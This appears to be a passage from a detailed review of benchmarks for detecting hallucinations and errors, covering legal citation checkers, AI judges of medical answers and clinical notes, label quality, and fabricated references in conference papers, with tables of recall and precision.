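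GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the errors without looking anything up. The planted fabricated citations probably raised this figure, because they name law report series that do not exist, and a model that knows the real series can recognize them as false from their format. A fabricated citation in a real filing is more likely to name a real series, so it would be harder to detect without a search.

Liu and colleagues count a flag as correct if it contains the marked error or lies within it, so the F1 scores are not comparable with those on other benchmarks. A program that flagged each excerpt as a single block would have a precision of 0.58, because 758 of the 1,300 excerpts contain an error. Its recall would be 758/1,107, or 0.68, and its F1 would be 0.63. That is higher than GPT-5's 0.55, although a lawyer could not tell from the flags which citation to fix.

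### What the missed errors show

Recall varies widely by type of error. The percentages also imply how many errors of each type are in the test set.

| Error | Number | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong case name | 57 | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong page reference | 53 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
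| Misquotation | 42 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresented content | 131 | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Liu and colleagues report lower recall on page references than on misrepresented content for every system except Qwen3.6-27B, where the two types are only two points apart. This contradicts their conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest type for all systems. Misrepresentation may still be the most harmful type, since it can change the outcome of a case. The published margin of error for Claude Code's 3.6% recall on page references (±14.0) is implausibly wide, but the 3.6% is consistent with its overall recall.

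Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page references to a lack of access, since many opinions' page numbers are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis. That explains part of the problem. Of the opinions retrieved across all agents, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text, and the agents were instructed not to report a page error when page numbers were missing. If the same share applied to the 53 wrong page references, an agent limited to the free database could still catch about 80% of them. With that database, GPT-5 caught 53% and Gemini caught 19%. Missing page numbers would therefore explain less than half of GPT-5's failures and a smaller share of Gemini's.

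GPT-5 missed 49 errors: 25 page references, 22 misrepresentations and two misquotations. Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of the misses to the 30-step limit and 30.6% to unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before checking every citation or returning the answer in the wrong format. They describe this analysis as covering only non-existent citations, wrong names and misquotations, but GPT-5 missed just two errors of those types. The percentages match 18 and 15 of the 49 misses, so they appear to cover every type of error. That leaves 16 misses for all other causes, including missing page numbers and misread opinions.

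However, the step limit and lack of access are related causes. When a search failed, GPT-5 often repeated it, and in 39.7% of excerpts it looked up the same citation more than once. An opinion missing from CourtListener can therefore use up steps the agent needs for other citations. Running the same agent with a paid database would show how many of the 18 misses were due to access, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

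A larger step budget would help, but long briefs would need a great many steps. GPT-5 used 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, or between four and five per citation. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking it at that rate would take more than 4,000 steps.

The 22 missed misrepresentations are the errors most likely to reflect poor legal reading, though some probably resulted from the step limit or stopping early. Thoroughness seems to matter as well as legal skill. GPT-5 used 37.3% of its actions to search within opinions it had already opened, while Qwen3-8B used 14.9% and caught only 45.8% of the misrepresentations.

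The 83.2% recall on misrepresentation may also overstate detection ability. About 60% of the benchmark's misrepresentations come from the model-written holdings, 86% of which are wrong. A judge that flagged every statement in that format would catch all of the misrepresentations there and raise few false alarms.

LePhantomCite's five error types also omit citations to overruled cases, the error for which legal knowledge may matter most. CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law. Lexis+ AI's answer about *Arturo D.* would fall outside the benchmark, even though overruled and otherwise inapplicable authorities contributed to 38% of that tool's hallucinated answers.

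### Genuine citations missing from the free database

Access also affects false alarms. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the briefs. Most of these use Westlaw or Lexis identification numbers. The test set has 132 such citations, all genuine.

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the citations missing from CourtListener as hallucinated and Qwen3.6-27B flagged 62.1%, apparently because they treated a failed lookup as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. In one excerpt, GPT-5 looked up *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, on CourtListener and found nothing, then searched the web and found a federal court document that cites the same case under the same number. In all, it confirmed 40 of the missing citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. All three models had equally poor access, so the difference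 comes from how they interpreted a failed search and whether they looked elsewhere.

Claude Code had the lowest false-alarm rate on these citations, at 10.9%. It often searched for the opinion's content and accepted the citation if it found the case, without confirming the Westlaw number, so it would miss an error in the number. In one real filing, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to a different case. LePhantomCite has no errors of this kind because Liu and colleagues did not alter any citation missing from CourtListener. The benchmark therefore measures only false alarms on such citations, not missed errors.

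Figures from Liu and colleagues suggest that gaps in the database account for a modest share of the weaker models' false alarms, although the researchers argue that the share is substantial. Gemini flagged 87 of the citations missing from the database, but its precision implies about 1,030 false alarms in total. GPT-5 flagged 33 of them and raised about 385 false alarms. The share could be larger if the models flagged several pieces of text for one missing citation, but most of the false alarms must still have other causes.

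Some of those flags may be correct. The agent found real mistakes in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and Liu and colleagues added 17 of them to the list of errors. They reviewed only the flags that concerned a case's existence, its name or a quotation, so a correct flag on a lawyer's loose description of a holding would still count as a false alarm.

People who represent themselves in court have the least access. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and that the federal courts' system charges by the page. In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII provides free court judgments, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

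### False alarms at realistic base rates

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, while recent ChatGPT models fabricated a much smaller share of the citations in their drafts. The test set has roughly 1,000 correct citations, so GPT-5 raised about 38 false alarms per 100 correct citations and Claude Code about six. If both performed the same on a draft with 1,000 citations, 66 of them fabricated as in GPT-5.1's output, GPT-5 would catch all 66 but raise about 355 false alarms, so about 16% of its flags would be right. Claude Code would catch about 57 and raise about as many false alarms. With 12 fabricated citations in 1,000, which was GPT-4o's lowest rate, about 3% of GPT-5's flags and 15% of Claude Code's would be right. A real draft would also contain some misquotations and misrepresented cases, which would make more of the flags correct.

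## Do planted errors stand for real ones, and who can label the real ones?

When Liu and colleagues tested their citation-checking agent, it found some mistakes that nobody had planted, such as "Plyer v. Doe". These counted as false alarms until the researchers added them to the answer key, because a key for planted errors lists only what someone put into the text. A key for natural errors, the ones that people and models make in ordinary work, can also be incomplete because it lists only the errors someone noticed.

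Most of the scores for MedHallu, MedHal, PARCEL and LePhantomCite come from planted errors. *HaluCheck*, a benchmark introduced in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), also uses them, because natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to annotate. Researchers who plant an error also know exactly where it is, and they can keep generating new items that no model has seen in training.

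Belikova and Rykov object that planted errors reflect the procedure that produced them, so a detector that finds planted errors may miss natural ones. They also describe a middle category, "semi-natural" errors, which a model makes by itself under conditions designed to provoke mistakes. These errors are genuine, but the sample overrepresents the kinds those conditions provoke.

Collecting natural errors can take a lot of reading. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, two experts compared 1,161 reviews from a machine-learning conference with the submitted papers. They found 20 hallucinations, or about 1.7%. If a detector caught 16 of the 20, its recall would be 0.80, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.92. The set is much better for measuring false alarms, because it has more than 1,100 reviews in which the experts found no hallucinations.

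### Omissions in clinical notes

Planted errors are a poor substitute for real ones if they are of a different kind. When AI scribes draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation, their errors are mostly omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Most planted-error benchmarks add or alter content instead.

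Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error and gave them to eight versions of an AI judge. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. If the errors were mixed in the proportions the audits found, the average would be only 0.67 to 0.77, even with the best figure for each kind. Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness on omissions seems to be specific to AI judges.

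The experiment also showed that planting an error does not guarantee a correct label. In 126 cases, the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but only 71 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts were stated in more than one place.

Notes written by clinicians were no better as an answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them, from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. One note turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave out some of what the patient said. Still, if a benchmark treated these notes as the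 truth, a judge would lose points for flagging the discrepancies.

The same study has some direct evidence that planted errors can help identify a better judge of natural errors, but not the right cut-off for it. Its best single-prompt judge lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. On real notes from commercial scribes, none of the cut-offs chosen on the benchmark worked. After the researchers reset the cut-off, this judge caught more flawed notes than the best of the original eight, with half the false-alarm rate.

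### MedHalu: experts, lay readers and older models

Planted errors make it easy to compare people with models, because the labels don't depend on either. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues made such a comparison in *MEDHALU*. Their benchmark, MedHalu (separate from MedHallu), has 2,077 answers to health questions from three collections. Medical experts wrote the questions in HealthQA, while those in LiveQA and MedicationQA came from the public.

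GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers from the correct ones. Depending on the instructions, a false answer had to contradict medical fact, contradict itself or stray from the question. About 74% of the answers are labelled hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give a macro-F1 of about 0.43.

Thirty people with medical degrees and 30 with no medical background judged a sample of 500 answers, with three people from each group judging each answer. Three 2023-generation models, Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received the question and the answer but no source. Agarwal and colleagues then asked the experts to explain their verdicts and added the explanations to the models' prompts. The table gives macro-F1.

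| Who judged | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Lay readers | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with expert reasoning | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 with expert reasoning | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B with expert reasoning | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

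The experts did best on all three sets. GPT-4 did worse than the lay readers on two of them but better on LiveQA, which has longer questions and was hard even for the experts.

The gain from expert reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because each explanation was about the answer the model had to judge and often nearly gave away the verdict. A hospital would not need the judge if it already had an expert's explanation for every answer.

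With the explanations, GPT-4 also became worse at telling wrong answers from right ones on HealthQA. Macro-recall, the average of the shares of hallucinated answers flagged and correct answers passed, fell from 0.67 to 0.63. If the mix of answers matched the full set, the published scores imply that GPT-4 alone caught about 47% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones, and that with the explanations it caught nearly all of the hallucinated answers but wrongly flagged about 73% of the correct ones. Macro-F1 rose because most answers in the set are hallucinated. On the other two sets, macro-recall improved from 0.53 to 0.58 and from 0.64 to 0.71.

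Some of MedHalu's labels are also doubtful. One question is about what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum. The answer "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you" is labeled a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, but a reader looking for false statements would not flag it.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the experts' verdicts matched the intended labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which they describe as almost perfect. Because three quarters of the answers were hallucinated, a kappa that high would require an accuracy of about 94%, but the experts' accuracy was 81%, 59% and 73% on the three sets. If both results describe the same verdicts, they are hard to reconcile. If the lower figures are right, either the experts missed many planted errors or GPT-3.5 often failed to produce the error it was told to make.

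### Beyond Majority Vote: a second look at chatbot answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested what happens when labels depend on people noticing errors. They collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B wrote 401 of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 and was instructed to plant a factual error in each.

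The responses are long, averaging about eight sections, and most of the text is correct. In one example from the annotation guidelines, a chatbot recommends killing a parasite in pork by freezing the meat for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F or 20 days at 5°F. Colder storage should take less time, but the error is easy to miss because the list looks official.

The labelling had three stages:

1. *First pass.* Eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers rated whole responses and then marked errors section by section. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each response. The professionals could rely on what they knew.
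2. *AI judge.* GPT-5 looked for factual problems in each section that contained a claim. It saw the question and the surrounding text but no source. The prompt warned that errors were fairly rare and told it to be very confident before reporting one.
3. *Adjudication.* Medical experts and fact-checkers separately reviewed 834 sections, most of them sections on which the earlier verdicts conflicted.

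At least two first-pass annotators had reviewed 1,741 of the sections with claims. They disagreed on 402 of these and unanimously passed 1,333. They agreed that there was an error in only six.

The adjudication pool included those 402 disputed sections, 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, and eight that only annotators had flagged. The other 35 came from responses meant to contain a planted error that nobody had found. Either everyone missed the error or GPT-4.1 had not inserted one where expected.

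The 21 medical experts were general practitioners. They first judged each section from their own knowledge, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 and could change their verdict. The 156 fact-checkers also read the comments, but they had to find published evidence and decide whether it showed an error. Most sections had one medical expert and one fact-checker.

| Verdict on the 834 sections | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
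|---|---|---|
| Error | 692 | 596 |
| No error | 120 | 172 |
| Adjudicators of the same kind disagreed | 22 | 66 |

GPT-5 had flagged 592 of the sections. The experts upheld about 530 of these flags (90%) and the fact-checkers 514 (87%). GPT-5 alone had raised 389 of the flags. Even if all the rejected flags were among those 389, the experts would still have upheld about 84% of them and the fact-checkers about 80%.

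Cecil and Freedman then scored the annotators and GPT-5 against an answer key made up of the adjudicators' verdicts where there were any and the annotators' unanimous verdicts elsewhere.

| Who judged | Recall, expert key | Precision, expert key | Recall, fact-checker key | Precision, fact-checker key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
| Students | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
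| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

On average, a first-pass annotator missed about four in five errors. The medical professionals missed the most, possibly because they did not have to look anything up. The three groups worked on different sections, so their ranking is uncertain, but all of them had low recall.

Some of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of the judgments they made before reading any comments, the experts found an error serious enough to hinder the patient's actions or understanding. Ratings of whole responses often did not reflect such errors. Most of the longer responses with the highest possible average rating had at least one section with an error.

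### Where the experts and fact-checkers differed

The experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the sections. Only the expert saw an error in about 150 sections, and only the fact-checker did in about 76. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts may have applied clinical knowledge that is hard to find in published sources, or that the comments influenced them more than the fact-checkers.

The questionnaire may have swayed the experts toward agreeing with the comments. If an expert initially saw no error or wanted to do more research, the form stated that earlier reviewers had researched the excerpt, even though GPT-5 had not looked anything up. It then asked for a new verdict "assuming the comments are correct", which is a leading question. The experts found an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in another 20% afterwards. The fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore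 a better test of GPT-5's flags, although the fact-checkers had also seen the comments.

The adjudicators also used a broader definition of error than the first-pass annotators, so some of the errors "missed" in the first pass were outside the annotators' task. The first-pass guidelines did not require annotators to verify references and did not count missing information as a factual error. About a fifth of the sections that adjudicators ruled wrong had a comment about a citation, and about a fifth had one about missing information.

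### How missing labels turn correct finds into false alarms

Suppose a set has 1,000 statements, 100 of them wrong, and the annotators notice only 20 of the errors. A judge flags 85 statements, of which 10 are correct and 75 are real errors, including 15 of the 20 the annotators noticed.

| | All 100 errors known | Only 20 errors labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Flags counted as correct | 75 | 15 |
| Flags counted as false alarms | 10 | 70 |
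| Precision | 88% | 18% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The judge's work is the same in both columns, but 60 correct finds have become false alarms. In general, if the annotators labelled a share c of the errors that the judge correctly found, and every error on their list is real, then

measured precision = c × true precision.

Here c is 15/75, or 0.2. Recall does not change in this example because the judge caught the labelled and unlabelled errors at the same rate. If annotators mostly notice the easy errors, measured recall will be too high.

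An incomplete list of errors can even reverse the ranking of two judges. A second judge might flag only 20 statements, of which 15 are errors on the annotators' list and five are correct statements. Its measured precision would be 75% and its F1 0.75, far above the first judge's 0.29, although it found only 15 of the 100 errors.

In Cecil and Freedman's data, GPT-5's precision depended on the answer key. When the key included only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, GPT-5 caught five of the six errors but had a precision of 2%. Against the adjudicated keys, its precision was 90%. The adjudicated keys also include the disputed sections, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same text. But adjudicators later upheld most of the flags that had counted as false alarms under the first key.

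This problem also affects other benchmarks with natural errors, especially if only one person labelled each text. According to Cecil and Freedman, most of the labels in MedExpert and in the MedVAL test set, *MedVAL-Bench*, come from a single annotator. False-alarm rates measured on such sets are probably too high. Planted errors largely avoid the problem if the text around them is correct.

### Rechecking the labels in MedExpert

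In *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Specialists in these fields annotated 540 language model responses for factual accuracy and completeness.

Cecil and Freedman ran their GPT-5 judge on MedExpert and sent 124 disputed sections to medical experts for adjudication.

| Source of the dispute | Adjudicators found an error | Adjudicators found no error |
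|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 flagged it, the specialist had not (65) | 51 | 14 |
| The specialist had marked it, GPT-5 had not (59) | 32 | 27 |

The adjudicators upheld 78% of GPT-5's flags and 54% of the specialists' marks. The 95% intervals are roughly 67% to 87% and 42% to 66%, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the specialists had labelled errors by their potential for clinical harm, while the adjudicators applied a broader standard. Some of the additional errors concerned which cheeses are safe in pregnancy or whether amniocentesis involves stirrups. At least one, a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, was potentially dangerous.

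GPT-5 had missed all 32 of the marked errors that the adjudicators upheld, so using it in place of the specialists would have removed real errors from the list.

### Agreement among experts and between judges and experts

A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) measured both. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers in their own field, with one answer in each pair from GPT-4o and the other from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The table compares these results with those of Cecil and Freedman.

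| Judgment | AI judge | Human judges with each other | AI judge with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better dietary advice | GPT-4 | 75% | 64% |
| Better mental health advice | GPT-4 | 72% | 60% |
| Error in a section, medical experts | GPT-5 | 81% | 72% |
| Error in a section, fact-checkers | GPT-5 | 67% | 77% |

Guessing would produce 50% agreement in the comparison of answers. The experts' agreement was well above that, and GPT-4's was closer to it. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four points in each field.

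On questions about accuracy alone, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%, or 67% when it acted as an expert. Each figure comes from only about ten questions, and the written explanations are more informative. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the more detailed answer and overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful. One psychologist, for instance, objected strongly to an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms.

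The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study agreed with each other 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they called nearly every section in the pool an error. The fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, not far above the 62% or so expected by chance. These figures come from the 114 and 203 sections that more than one adjudicator reviewed, while GPT-5's figures cover the whole pool. GPT-5 agreed with the fact-checkers more often than they agreed with each other, but they had read its comments before their final verdict, which probably raised its agreement.

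An AI judge and an expert can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether medical answers left out information patients need for their safety. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about conditions such as preeclampsia.

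On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-3.3-70B both reached the best AUROC for completeness, 0.56. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini caught 93% of the incomplete answers, but only 35% of the answers it flagged were incomplete. Flagging every answer would have been about as useful, since 34% of all the answers were incomplete.

Incomplete labels could explain part of this result, but probably not most of it. Let A be the judge's true AUROC, and let m be the share of answers labelled complete that are in fact incomplete. If the judge scores these like the other incomplete answers, then

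measured AUROC = (1 − m)A + m/2.

A judge with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.56 only if m were 0.8, meaning that four out of five answers the clinicians considered complete were missing something important. It is more plausible that the judge is weak at detecting omissions, which also agrees with the results on clinical notes.

Evidence from law is thinner. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model's grades diverged substantially from the human examiners'. The examiners also observed that written judgments from the strongest models, notably GPT-4.1, could look professional to a non-expert at first glance. Style might also have swayed the grading model, which would explain the divergence, but the exam results don't establish this.

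### Do judges now find errors that experts miss?

GPT-5's results partly support the argument that experts, not AI judges, are now the weak point. GPT-5 found hundreds of errors that first-pass annotators had missed, and fact-checkers using published evidence upheld at least 80% of the flags that only it had raised. Cecil and Freedman also ran GPT-5 nine more times and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times. Against the expert key, median recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, still far above the annotators' 21%. Median precision was 82% for GPT-5 and 83% for Gemini, but adjudicators never reviewed the new flags, some of which may have been correct.

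But GPT-5 did not flag 173 sections in which the adjudicating experts saw errors, or 115 in which the fact-checkers did. The study also does not show how many errors both GPT-5 and the annotators missed, because the adjudicators did not review a random sample of the roughly 1,300 unflagged sections. If one in ten of these contained an error, there would be about 130 more errors, and GPT-5's recall would fall by roughly ten percentage points.

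The experts' low recall also seems to reflect limited attention more than limited knowledge. Medical professionals who read whole responses in the first pass caught about 12% of the errors. When other medical experts looked at one short excerpt at a time, they found an error in 65% of their judgments before seeing any comments. They knew that some reviewers had flagged problems, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, doctors seem able to recognize many of these errors when shown the right passage, and an AI judge can point them to it cheaply.

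MedHalu appears to contradict this, since its experts clearly outperformed GPT-4. The newer model could explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. MedHalu's readers gave one verdict on each answer, and three quarters of the answers were hallucinated, so they had reason to be suspicious throughout. Cecil and Freedman's annotators had to find occasional errors in long, mostly correct text, which is closer to a clinician's task when reviewing a chatbot's output. Running GPT-5 on the 500 MedHalu answers that the experts judged would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

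## Is checking against a source enough? The case of scientific text

Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers judged medical statements by comparing them with published evidence. In science, that evidence may itself be incomplete or wrong. A summary can match a paper's abstract and still overstate the study, because the abstract may omit limitations that appear only in the full text. The paper can also be wrong, in which case an accurate summary repeats the error. SciFact doesn't test for either problem, because its labels record only whether an abstract supports or contradicts a claim.

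Checking scientific text involves at least three tasks, which make different demands on a judge.

| Task | Question | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fabricated references | Does the cited paper exist as described? | A bibliographic index |
| Checking citation support | Does the cited paper support the sentence? | The full cited paper |
| Finding errors inside papers | Is the paper itself right? | Expertise in the method |

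### Fabricated references at conferences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. They used software to extract 741,656 references from 17,842 papers.
2. They selected references that mentioned the ACL conferences or the arXiv preprint archive, and looked up the titles in four databases.
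3. They compared each cited title s₁ with each database title s₂ by computing 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|), where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. If no title scored at least 0.9, the reference became a candidate.
4. They searched for the candidates by hand. A reference counted as fabricated if no such paper existed, or if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong.

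Of the 2,950 papers with a candidate, only 295 had a confirmed fabrication. Many of the false alarms came from software misreading the PDF. All ten papers with nine or more candidates had a fabricated reference, compared with 5.5% of those with only one. A conference could save work by checking only papers with several candidates, but 123 of the 295 affected papers had just one.

The organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also combined software with human review in 2026. They say their system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real paper whose foreign title had been translated into English. At least three people reviewed a flagged submission before the organisers rejected it. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, collected 807 fabricated references from 647 of the rejected submissions.

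The chairs of ACL 2026 found references to non-existent work in over 100 papers they had already accepted. Senior members of the programme committee confirmed the findings, and the chairs rejected the papers.

The evidence from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, is less independent. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references there, but the data come from GPTZero, which sells a reference checker and whose own staff confirmed the flags.

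| Conference papers | Number checked | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024, published | 7,236 | 20 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025, published | 10,606 | 275 (2.6%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | 4,841 | 53 (1.1%) |
| ICLR 2026, submitted | 19,525 | At least 647 (3.3%) |

The differences between conferences may partly reflect how thoroughly each group searched. The increase at the computational linguistics conferences is stronger evidence of a trend because Sakai and colleagues used the same method in both years. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar increase at a computing education conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, from 3 fabricated references in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

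Fabricated references are also becoming more common in journals. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found one in about every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in about every 277 in early 2026. Language models may be one cause, but paper mills, which sell fake research, also invent references, and honest authors may copy a faulty entry from Google Scholar.

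### How often checkers flag real references

Unlike the models in Med-HALT's PubMed tests, a reference checker can look papers up, so its main difficulty is avoiding false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a benchmark of 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are real and come mainly from machine-learning papers published between 2021 and 2023. The rest have one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented identifier or swapped authors, and most of these errors are planted.

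HALLMARK treats 2% as a realistic base rate, but the conference counts suggest a lower one. If ICLR submissions had about 42 references each, like the computational linguistics papers, the 807 fabrications would be about one reference in 1,000. That is a minimum, because the organisers may have missed some. The last two columns of the table below give the precision at each base rate, calculated from recall and the false-alarm rate.

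| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 0.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% | 2.6% |

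Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more errors, but also led it to flag more real papers. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, much as weaker models did with legal citations.

Lookups are better used in the last row, where a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, checks every reference first and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude. However, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the benchmark, and they regard its results as an upper bound.

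False-alarm rates also vary with the age of the papers, the wording of the prompt and the date of the test. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76%, probably because the papers were unfamiliar. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate roughly doubled from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026, on the same test and under the same model name. A conference would therefore need to test its checker shortly before using it.

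Li, Lin and Ma found lower rates for some newer models. Their benchmark allows a third verdict, "potential", when the evidence about a reference is inconclusive. The systems below read the references from PDFs.

| Checker | Real references called hallucinated | Faulty references called hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 57.8% |
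| CiteTracer | 6.8% | 99.8% |
| GPTZero | 37.2% | 67.5% |

CiteTracer is Li, Lin and Ma's own system, and it may score better because it uses the same error categories as the benchmark. The extra "potential" verdict also makes the models look more accurate. Opus gave that verdict to another 4.6% of the real references, which someone would also have to check. GPTZero had no such option. Its false-alarm rate here shows how much the NeurIPS count depends on the staff who reviewed its flags.

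The figures developers report for their own methods can look much better. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports a false-positive rate below 0.5% on 1,212 references for the method it proposes. The test did not use a shared benchmark, so this figure is not comparable with the others.

The rates also depend on what counts as a hallucinated reference. Li, Lin and Ma's benchmark treats a reference to a real paper as hallucinated if it gives the year as 2022 instead of 2023. Sakai and colleagues required at least two wrong details. *CiteAudit* (2026) does not count missing page numbers or small formatting differences. In HALLMARK, bibtex-updater alone ranks ahead of its combination with a language model if flags on real papers with wrong details count as false alarms. A conference that rejects papers for fabricated references has to settle this definition before choosing a checker.

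### Does the cited paper support the sentence?

A reference can be accurate and still not support the sentence that cites it. In 2025, the SciHal shared task, a competition for research teams, tested whether detectors could find unsupported claims in answers from Scopus AI, a research assistant that searches scientific abstracts. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,592 claims from answers to 488 questions in medicine, engineering, computer science, environmental science and biology. Each answer had up to 20 abstracts as evidence.

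A language model planted errors in 65% of the claims. Subject experts then labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and identified the type of error, such as a wrong number, a missing condition or a misinterpretation. In one example of misinterpretation, a 30% reduction in heart disease risk becomes the elimination of that risk.

The experts judged 1,762 claims to be supported, although only about 1,600 were unmodified. They therefore judged at least about 150 of the modified claims to be still supported by the abstracts.

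Labelling took about seven minutes per claim. One expert labelled each claim, and a second labelled it again if an AI judge disagreed with the first expert. A third expert settled these disputed claims, which made up about half of the dataset. The first two experts chose the same broad label on only 55% of the disputed claims, with a low Cohen's kappa of 0.297.

The experts differed most on subtle errors. The first expert marked 105 of the disputed claims as missing critical information and the second marked 79, but they agreed on only four. A judge trained on one expert's labels could learn a standard that another expert would reject.

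The best team's weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label according to how common the label is, was 0.62 for the three broad labels and 0.47 for the eight detailed ones. All the test claims came from the disputed half. Scoring the first expert's labels against the second's gives a weighted F1 of about 0.54 for the broad labels and 0.43 for the detailed ones. The comparison is rough because the teams' answer key also included the third expert's decisions, but much of the teams' apparent error may reflect disagreement about the labels.

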